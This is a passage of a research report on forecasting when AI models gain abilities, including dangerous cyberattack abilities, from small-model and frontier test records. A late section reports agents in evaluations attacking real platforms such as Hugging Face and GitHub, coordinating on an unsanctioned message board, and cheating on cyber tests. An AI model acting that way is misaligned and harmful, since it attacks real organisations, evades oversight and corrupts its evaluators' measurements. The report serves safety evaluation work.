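Several groups have tested models of different sizes on the same tasks under the same conditions, though most of their models were much smaller than today's leading ones. Their experiments address whether a small model's score of zero contains no information about the target, or whether the model has a trace of the ability that an ordinary test is too coarse to detect. Benchmark records leave this question open.

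### More attempts per item

If a model's true pass rate on an item is p, it will fail n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 100 failures in a row, the true pass rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, but after 10,000 it could plausibly be only as high as about 0.03%.

More attempts are enough only if the pass rate doesn't rise too steeply with compute. Suppose the target model will solve an item half the time, and the item's pass rate follows the power law that OpenAI used for GPT-4. If the exponent k is 0.3, a model with a thousandth of the target's compute would solve the item 0.4% of the time, and 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. If k is 0.5, the smaller model's pass rate would be about one in three billion, and no practical number of attempts would find a success.

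Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced PassUntil, which concentrates attempts on hard items. A model attempts each item until it has succeeded once or twice, and the estimated pass rate is successes divided by attempts. The method still needs a cap on attempts, which Hu and colleagues set at 10,000 for HumanEval and 100,000 for other tasks. Estimates from so few successes are noisy and, on average, too high. If the true pass rate is 0.1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 0.7%, and stopping at the second gives about 0.2%.

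Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the largest one. Their curve has the same form as OpenAI's, with the number of parameters N in place of compute:

pass rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

They fitted it once to each task's average score and then separately to each item. Besides HumanEval, they used Date Understanding, which requires reasoning about dates, and Emoji Movie, in which a model names a film from a row of emojis.

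| Task | Training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the item-by-item forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value. On Emoji Movie, the forecast was 19% too high. Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, and small models score zero on it in ordinary tests. Still, by giving the models enough attempts, Hu and colleagues found a trend that gave a usable forecast.

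The 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, so the forecasts did not extrapolate far. The small models also solved the hardest items too rarely for Hu and colleagues to fit a curve. For these items, they instead predicted the target model's loss on the correct answer and converted it into a pass rate, using the relation between loss and pass rate on easier items. Like a map-back, this works only if hard items behave like easy ones.

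A test with few attempts per problem can miss rare successes, as one HumanEval problem shows. The three smallest models never solved it, while the models with 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 billion parameters solved it 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. All the published rates for this problem are multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests 1,600 attempts per model. With 100 attempts each, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that none of the six models solved it, and Xu and colleagues' method would then have dropped it. Fitting Hu and colleagues' curve to the three non-zero rates and extending it to 70 billion parameters gives a pass rate of about 30%. This extrapolates very far from three points, one of which seems to rest on a single success, but it shows how a problem could go from never solved to often solved without any break in its curve.

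Other tasks did not follow the curve. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to infer an unusual rule, such as how to rearrange a date, from four examples. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster relative to the curve as models grew, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with up to 100,000 attempts per item.

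Hu and colleagues think a model may have several internal mechanisms for the same task. As a made-up example, suppose one mechanism gives a pass rate of 0.7% in a small model and improves slowly, with α at 0.1, while another gives 0.0006% but improves quickly, with α at 0.5. The small models' results would reflect only the slow mechanism. In a model 100 times larger, the slow mechanism would reach about 4% and the fast one 30%. Hu and colleagues showed that a curve of this kind fits the five tasks, but they did not use it to predict any results in advance, and they call their test of the hypothesis superficial.

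All these models were tiny. The largest used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of the compute of Xu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model.

### Rare outputs over many queries

A model may also produce a harmful output so rarely that a test of a few hundred queries misses it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely such outputs become when users send many more queries. They measured the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, then looked at how this probability rises from the most effective query in 100 to the most effective in 1,000 and beyond.

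The method assumes that the negative logarithm of this probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the best of 100 queries works 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. Extending the power law gives about 0.6% for the best of 10,000 and 2% for the best of 100,000. Jones and colleagues fitted this power law to the ten most effective queries in the test set.

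Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries for each substance. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that a model would give instructions in response to any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. Underestimates are usually more dangerous for a safety team than overestimates. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution.

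In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by writing down one harmful answer and computing the probability the model assigned to it, which is above zero even when the model would almost never produce that answer. This probability leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability for any query would exceed 50%.

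Jones and colleagues worked with commercial models, which makes this the experiment closest to real use, although newer models have since replaced them. But the forecasts cover more queries to an existing model and don't predict what a larger model will be able to do. Many of the rare outputs were also rare because the developer had trained the model to refuse, so they are weak evidence about how a missing ability would develop. The method can detect a dangerous ability that an existing model already has but a short test misses.

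### Strict scores and partial credit

An item can also look unsolved because its scoring is strict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many apparent jumps come from the choice of score. If an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. A steady rise in p can then look like a sudden new ability. For a task with ten steps:

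| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The share of fully correct answers rose abruptly with model size. When they instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model's share of fully correct answers was above chance.

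"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two strict scores, exact match with the correct answer or choice of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers could create apparent jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a model labelled several images in a row correctly. They argue that some reported jumps seem to be artefacts of the scoring, but they do not claim that real jumps are impossible.

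Smoother scores do not always remove the jump. If Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right, the probability of the correct answer should improve steadily. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on MMLU and C-Eval this probability began to rise only once training loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

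Schaeffer and colleagues later found that results on multiple-choice tests also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model assigns 2% to the correct option, 1% to the most likely wrong one, and the rest to text outside the options. A larger model assigns 6% and 8%. The correct option is now three times as likely, yet the larger model gets the question wrong. Even the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities of all the options, did little to restore the relation between compute and results. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters might be able to fit scaling curves to the probabilities of the wrong options.

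A more basic objection is that the strict score is the relevant one when a harmful plan works only if every step succeeds. If a model's success rate on each of ten steps rises steadily from 70% to 95%, its chance of completing the plan rises from about 3% to 60%. That is a real change to someone worried about the plan, even if progress on single steps was smooth.

The smoother per-step score is still useful for forecasting success on the whole plan. Small models may fail the whole plan in every attempt but succeed at single steps often enough to show a trend. A safety team could forecast each step separately and multiply the results, but multiplying compounds small errors. For a ten-step plan, a forecast of 90% per step when the true rate is 95% gives 35% for the whole plan instead of 60%. Steps also differ in difficulty, and one very hard step can keep the overall success rate near zero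 even when the average rate per step is high.

A strict score can also understate the danger. If a user can recognise a failed step and retry it once, a 70% chance of success per step becomes 91%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 2.8% to 39%. The right score therefore depends on how much help and feedback the user has, and a model that scores zero on an item may already be useful to a competent person.

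### Training runs that differ only by chance

More attempts and finer scores measure one trained model more precisely, but they don't show whether another training run of the same size would have turned out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by repeating training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

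In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer numbers well and others mostly failed, with few in between. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model per size could have seen a sudden jump or a fairly smooth line, depending on the seeds.

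The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of counting correct answers, so it wasn't just an effect of strict scoring. They also found a real threshold, since models with one layer never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were. But the first successful runs appeared at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded.

They repeated the experiment with two existing language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. To avoid training each model from scratch many times, they replaced part of the top of the network with random values and continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts for each mix. When 10% of the mix was MMLU, the smaller model's runs split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the larger model's runs scored around 25% or higher.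 The smaller model's runs all reached that level too when MMLU made up more than 20% of the mix.

This is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities than it may seem. The runs that scored near zero had failed to learn the format of a multiple-choice answer, a much simpler skill than most hazardous tasks require. Restarting the top of a trained network also may not produce the same variation as training from scratch. This is hard to check at frontier scale because 80 training runs would be far too expensive.

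If the pattern does hold for larger models, an item may go unsolved only because none of the small models tested happened to acquire the ability. If each training run had a 10% chance of producing a model that can solve an item, whatever its size, there would be a 43% chance that none of eight small models, the number Xu and colleagues used, could solve it. More attempts with the same eight models would not help much to reveal the ability, but training a few more small models might.

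Chance could also explain some erratic items. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size in which average accuracy fell as models grew. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while accuracy among the successful runs did not fall. A forecaster with one model per size would have seen only an irregular curve and might have dropped the task.

A good forecast would then give the probability of success and the expected score for successful runs. If the target had a 30% chance of scoring 90% and a 70% chance of scoring zero, the average would be 27%, a score that no run would get. A developer who trains the target only once could be surprised by the result even if the forecast was correct.

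### Finetuning small models

A developer can also try to bring out an ability before it appears on its own. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this by finetuning small models, or training them further on examples of a particular task. The finetuned models began to beat chance at a higher training loss, and therefore with less compute, than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt. With more finetuning examples, this happened at an even higher loss.

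Snell and colleagues modelled performance as flat until loss falls to a value E, after which it rises in a straight line. They described how E changes with the number of finetuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues estimated the constants k, α and C by finetuning small models on different amounts of data. They then lowered D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without finetuning.

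Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open series OpenLLaMA and tested the prediction on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which models judge whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored close to chance, and the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. To see how far ahead the method works, they then removed the most advanced checkpoints from the fit. The predictions still succeeded when the remaining checkpoints had used 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

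These factors are far below OpenAI's factor of 1,000, but OpenAI forecast only problems that its small models could already solve. Snell and colleagues had no such successes to extrapolate from. Their experiment is good evidence that a score near chance can hide a usable signal.

They also tried a harder test with APPS, a programming benchmark. The three LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of its problems. After finetuning the models, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against. The predicted gap in loss was only about 0.15, so at this scale an error of 0.1, which counted as a success in the main test, could mean a large error in model size.

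The method predicts when performance begins to rise, but not how high it will get. Snell and colleagues also doubt that finetuning would work as well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of AI agents. To apply the method to hazardous items, a developer would need many worked examples of a dangerous task, often several hundred, and would have to train models to perform it. Where that is too risky, simpler related tasks might serve instead. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes research that uses small models' results on such proxy tasks to predict abilities that appear later.

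### Precursors inside the model

Some abilities depend on an internal mechanism that forms before they show up in a model's answers. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether such a mechanism gives advance warning of one ability, induction. When a model using induction meets a token that occurred earlier in the text, it looks up what followed last time and predicts the same again. To do this, the model first has to develop a component that attends to the previous token.

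Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The models acquired it in almost the same order as they formed the previous-token component, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 means identical order). The component gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

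The models' behaviour also improved slightly before the ability appeared, but the timing of that improvement had a correlation of only −0.03 with when the ability appeared. In this experiment, a forecaster who looked only at answers could not have told which model would acquire the ability first. Inspecting the models' components was much more informative than extrapolating from their early scores.

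A precursor can also form for other reasons. Howe designed a second artificial language, in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not learn induction. The component formed in all ten, so an alarm based on it alone would have been wrong every time. An alarm that also required some early improvement in behaviour gave no false warnings, even though that improvement had been useless for timing.

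Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new models. The predicted interval contained the true time in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different language. Changing the learning rate or the batch size altered the warning time, but the precursor consistently appeared after about 84% of the steps needed to acquire the ability. A revised rule based on that proportion succeeded in all five runs of a third test.

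This warning comes during the target's training, so it can't replace a forecast made before training, but a developer could use it to pause a run. Howe also examined public checkpoints of much larger models. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, the previous-token component was present after one billion tokens of training, when the model still showed no induction. Induction was present by the next checkpoint Howe examined, after 21 billion tokens. These checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing precisely.

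Induction is unusual because researchers already understand a precursor to it. No one has identified precursors for most of the abilities that worry safety teams. To measure false alarms, a team would also need comparison models that cannot acquire the ability. Howe trained 33 such models on a single consumer graphics card, but a developer of frontier models could not do the same at full scale.

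## Test records of frontier models on hazardous tasks

Most of the abilities in these experiments, including induction, are harmless. Evaluators test for dangerous abilities mainly in finished frontier models, so they rarely have results from a series of small models to extrapolate. The closest substitute is to treat older releases as the small models and the newest as the target, then look at tasks that the older ones never solved. Because releases differ in training methods as well as compute, this comparison can show whether hard hazardous tasks soon become solvable, but not why.

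Among hazardous tasks, cyberattacks probably have the fullest public record of test results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023 and often gives successive models the same tasks.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model attacks without human help. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the newest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately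 planted way in.

The table combines these results with later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and run counts from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Model | The Last Ones, average steps | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed | Zero Energy, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
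| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | 12 of 12 |

On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, the average number of steps completed rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed every step, and these account for about four-fifths of the rise. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. One possible explanation is that the task has a hard stretch near the middle that Mythos Preview sometimes got through. A forecaster who correctly predicted an average of 22 steps could still have predicted no full completions.

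The underlying improvement may have been modest, though. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, but its true completion rate could still be as high as 26%, and Mythos Preview's three successes are consistent with a similar rate.

Zero Energy is a much clearer case of a task going from never solved to always solved. GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its twelve failures are compatible with a true completion rate of up to 22%. Twelve successes are compatible with a rate as low as 78%, so the rate more than tripled even at those limits. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the evaluators at AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

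The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models ran with their cyber safeguards off. According to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026), no security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave Astra a head start. These conditions make it hard to judge the danger to a real company, but they matter less for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol had the same advantages.

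A forecaster who treated each range as one item and kept only those an earlier model had completed would have left out The Last Ones when forecasting Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower when forecasting the later version of Mythos Preview, and Zero Energy when forecasting GPT-6 Astra. Scoring The Last Ones step by step would have kept its early steps but dropped any that no earlier model had reached. Because the attack ends with control of the whole network, this rule would tend to keep the less dangerous steps.

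A model can also score zero for reasons that have little to do with the hazard. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary IT sections, so its failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

### Would a selection rule drop hazardous tasks more often?

Three ranges are too few to answer this, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses results on 71 shorter cyber tasks from AISI. In each task, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 each made five attempts at every task. A task counted as unlocked if a model solved it at least twice. All ten models unlocked the same 27 tasks.

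They also tested six models on ordinary benchmarks, including TerminalBench (tasks in a command-line terminal) and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering problems). This allows a rough comparison between hazardous and harmless tasks. The last column shows how much the estimated chance of unlocking a task of average difficulty rose from the oldest model to the newest.

| Test | Tasks | Not unlocked by every model | Rise in chance of unlocking |
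|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 67% | 63 points |
| Cyber tasks | 71 | 62% | 49 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 61% | 19 points |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 42% | 25 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 29% | 4 points |

(The table leaves out HealthBench, a medical benchmark that gives partial marks and so has no natural line between solved and unsolved.)

OpenAI's rule for HumanEval kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved. Applied to these ten models, with two successes required instead of one, the rule would drop 62% of the cyber tasks. This share is larger than for the two software benchmarks and about the same as for Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI set aside 9% of HumanEval, but comparing the two figures somewhat overstates the difference, because ten models had to solve each cyber task instead of six, with half as many attempts per model.

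The rule therefore seems to drop hazardous tasks because they are hard. There is no sign that it drops them more often than harmless tasks of similar difficulty. But many forecasts use easier benchmarks, such as GSM8K. If a developer added the cyber tasks to a collection of such benchmarks, the rule would probably drop a disproportionate share of the hazardous items, which would meet the first condition for a hidden danger.

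Xu and colleagues keep a test item if any of their small models solves it. A rule like this would drop far fewer tasks if the older frontier models served as the small models than it would in a real forecast, where the small models would be much weaker. According to AISI, the best models available two years before Mythos Preview could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Models with a few billion parameters might well fail almost the whole suite, and the forecast would then cover hardly any of it.

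The second condition is that pass rates on hazardous items rise sharply. The chance of unlocking a task rose more for cyber tasks than for those on any other test in the table except FrontierMath, which has only 12 tasks. The gains were concentrated on the harder cyber tasks, partly because tasks that every model already solved left no room for improvement. Newer models were also more consistent, succeeding in a larger share of their attempts at tasks they had unlocked.

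No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, so a rule that kept only tasks models had already completed would have removed all of them. A year later, the best model, Mythos Preview, succeeded on these tasks 73% of the time. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the AI security company Irregular found that success on its hard tier rose from near zero to roughly 60%.

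Many models were released that year, however, so the rise need not have been sudden. Scores on the 71 tasks rose with nearly every new model; the rank correlation between the ten models' scores and their release dates is 0.94. The correlation doesn't show whether the increases were equal, and even if the average rose steadily, individual tasks could have gone from never solved to always solved in one release.

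The cyber record may also contain erratic items. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Some of this is probably noise. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task on each of five attempts, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time by chance. A forecaster who dropped every task with a falling score would therefore lose some hazardous tasks that are suitable for forecasting.

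### A trend that two models beat

AISI also measures a model's cyber ability by its time horizon, the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks the model can complete with a given reliability. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

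A rough calculation suggests that the trends were off by more than a year for long tasks. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings. If each doubling took 4.7 months, the best models would have reached 80% success on eight-hour tasks around August 2027, or at the end of 2028 at the older rate. But Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded on every attempt at all six AISI tasks longer than eight hours, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

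Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had timed few human experts on them. But if its estimates of human time were twice the true times, correcting them would make the predicted date only one doubling, or 4.7 months, earlier. A bigger weakness is that the calculation starts from a single model, which may not have been exactly on the trend line. Some tasks that are hard for people are also easy for AI models, so the six long tasks may have been easier for a model than their length suggests.

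This is the closest thing to a hazard forecast that anyone can compare with later results, but AISI made the February estimate internally and describes its curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction. AISI also fitted the curve to frontier models' results on the whole suite, without a selection rule. The curve still rose too slowly, so dropped items can't explain this miss, though dropping items might have made it larger.

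The trend would still have helped a safety team estimate roughly how fast cyber abilities were improving. It didn't depend much on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one was left out. Evaluators could also see partial progress on The Last Ones before any model completed it. But a team relying on the trend to have safeguards in place before a model could complete eight-hour tasks would have been more than a year late. Evaluators can therefore use pooled scores to anticipate long attacks, but this record gives little reason to trust the scores to predict when those attacks will come.

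Developers behind the frontier can get earlier warning, perhaps by several months, if they test an anchor model on the tasks that the forecast leaves out. In July 2026, AISI reported that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### More tokens, later versions and new models

A score can rise because a developer has trained a better model, or because evaluators have given the model better tools or more time to work. Only a rise that comes from a better model can show a jump with training compute.

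The effect of working time is the easiest to isolate, because evaluators can test the same model with different token limits. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The apparent pace of progress therefore depends partly on how long evaluators let the models work.

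A low token limit can also leave some items unsolved in every attempt. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. More attempts at the old limit might never have shown that models could solve these tasks, because every attempt would have ended too early. A low limit affects the longest tasks most, because the number of tokens needed rises roughly with the time a human needs to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A 20-hour task therefore needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

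Testing at the higher limit of 50 million tokens is affordable for a large developer. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. Before dropping a hazardous item because models always fail it, a forecaster should check whether the models had enough tokens to finish.

To let models work for longer, AISI used software that summarised earlier parts of an attempt when they no longer fitted into the model's working memory. AISI says it cannot tell precisely how much of the gains came from such software and how much from the models themselves. In the analysis of the 71 tasks, all ten models worked under similar conditions, so most of the improvement there probably came from the models.

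Developers can also improve a model without releasing a new one. The later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI takes this as evidence that notable jumps don't always require a new release. That may be right, but with only ten attempts each, the difference on The Last Ones could easily be luck.

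None of these results isolates the effect of training compute, because AISI plots scores against release dates or the number of tokens used during a test. Without a controlled comparison of model sizes, nobody can tell whether Zero Energy lies on a steep but predictable curve or breaks from it.

Some recorded successes may also overstate ability, because a model that cheats could appear to solve a task without having the ability the task was meant to test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If newer models cheat more successfully, cheating could also exaggerate how much ability has risen.

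### Other hazards and private tasks

Autonomous research is a separate concern because a model that can do it could speed up the development of its successors. The nearest comparable trend is for software engineering, which covers only part of that work. The research non-profit METR estimates time horizons for software tasks, and AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon at 80% reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to 4 months. This trend seems smoother than the one for cyberattacks, but it could still hide a jump on particular tasks, because adding one model rarely moves a fitted trend by much.

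The cyber results may be a poor guide to multiple-choice biology tests, where few questions count as never solved because models can guess the answers. Practical biology tests may resemble the cyber ranges more closely. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited information, a task that weak models could fail completely. Successive models' results on that test would be more relevant to dropped items than another multiple-choice score.

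For cyberattacks, the main obstacle is that item-level data are not public, and AISI and Irregular both keep their cyber tasks private. McFadyen and colleagues plot each task's difficulty against the release date of the first model to unlock it, but the plot doesn't show how often weaker models had solved the task. A task whose success rate jumped from 0% to 80% would look the same as one whose rate passed through 10% and 30% on the way.

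Without scores for every model on every task, outsiders can't apply a selection rule to the hazardous tasks and see how a later model does on the dropped ones. They also can't check whether the kept cyber tasks would have predicted the dropped ones, or whether dropped hazardous tasks improve faster than equally hard harmless ones. The published results show that hard hazardous tasks can go from unsolved to routinely solved within a year or less, but not how often that happens without any earlier sign. AISI could answer much of this without revealing the tasks by publishing anonymous pass rates for each model and task.

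### Hazards without test items

Some dangerous behaviour appears in tests not designed to measure it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

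AISI had a similar problem in its own tests that month. Its investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts by seven models on two cyber ranges, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI disclosed that some of the malicious activity took place on GitHub, a real platform for software developers. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the models' cyber safeguards. It saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic has also reported that Claude hacked three organisations during an evaluation, according to Mobile Europe.

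A forecaster could have kept every item in these evaluations and predicted every score correctly but still missed the attacks, because no item measured whether the agents would stay within the test. Evaluators found the attacks by examining what the agents had done. To forecast such behaviour, forecasters would first have to define it and measure how often it occurs in weaker models.

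## Statistical ways to correct the bias or bound it

When a hazard corresponds to test items, a forecaster can try to correct for the items that the selection rule dropped, or at least work out how far off the forecast could be. Every method for doing this assumes something about the dropped items. Most also need the target model's results on the kept items, so before that model is trained, a forecaster has to use predicted scores or practise on an older large model.

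### Bounds that assume almost nothing

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts by asking what the data imply if the missing values could be anything at all. A pass rate can't be below 0 or above 1. If f is the share of items kept and K is the target's accuracy on them, the full score F must therefore satisfy

f × K ≤ F ≤ f × K + (1 − f)

In the 100-item example, the rule keeps 70 items and the forecast for them is 60%. The full score therefore lies between 42%, if the target fails all 30 dropped items, and 72%, if it solves them all.

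Item forecasts always meet this assumption, because it holds for any pass rate. The weak point is K, which the forecaster has to predict. If the true K could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, the bounds widen to 0.385 and 0.755.

For a given K, the gap between the bounds equals the share of items dropped, regardless of how many items the benchmark has. On the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues forecast, that gap would be 6 points for MMLU-Pro, 23 for MATH and 47 for BBH. Their forecast errors without an anchor model were 1.3, 4.0 and 1.0 points, respectively. In that backtest, worst-case bounds would have greatly exaggerated the uncertainty.

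A forecaster can narrow the bounds by assuming that the target does no better, on average, on the dropped items than on the kept ones. The full score then can't exceed K, and the range shrinks to between 0.42 and 0.60. This assumption is plausible when most of the dropped items are hard. It is riskier for a benchmark like BBH, where the filter dropped items of every difficulty, because a target that overcame whatever made the small models erratic might do as well on those items as on the rest.

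Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" describes this trade-off, in which stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. Manski also notes that the available data cannot refute an assumption that concerns only the missing values. Developers can eventually check such an assumption, though, by testing an older large model on the dropped items and later testing the target model on them.

For hazardous items, the bounds can be useless. If the rule dropped all five hazardous items in the example, the bounds on the target's average pass rate for them would be 0 and 1, which hold for any pass rate. The extra assumption doesn't help, because it allows the target to solve up to 18 of the 30 dropped items, and those 18 could include all five hazardous ones. Keeping even a few hazardous items narrows the bounds. If the rule had kept two of the five and the forecast for those two was 40%,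 the bounds for all five would be 0.16 and 0.76.

Outside information about each item could narrow the bounds further. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses language model predictions as "shadow variables", which are related to the missing value but, once that value is known, unrelated to whether it is missing. In a partly simulated customer-service dataset, even simple predictions narrowed the bounds by about 89% on average.

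A forecaster could try the same with a language model's ratings of how hard each item looks, but the condition would probably fail. If the target solves two items equally often but the small models solved only one of them, the one they never solved will usually look harder, so the rating is still related to whether the rule dropped the item. The method also requires estimating how ratings relate to the target's real scores, which don't exist before training.

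### How far off the guess would have to be

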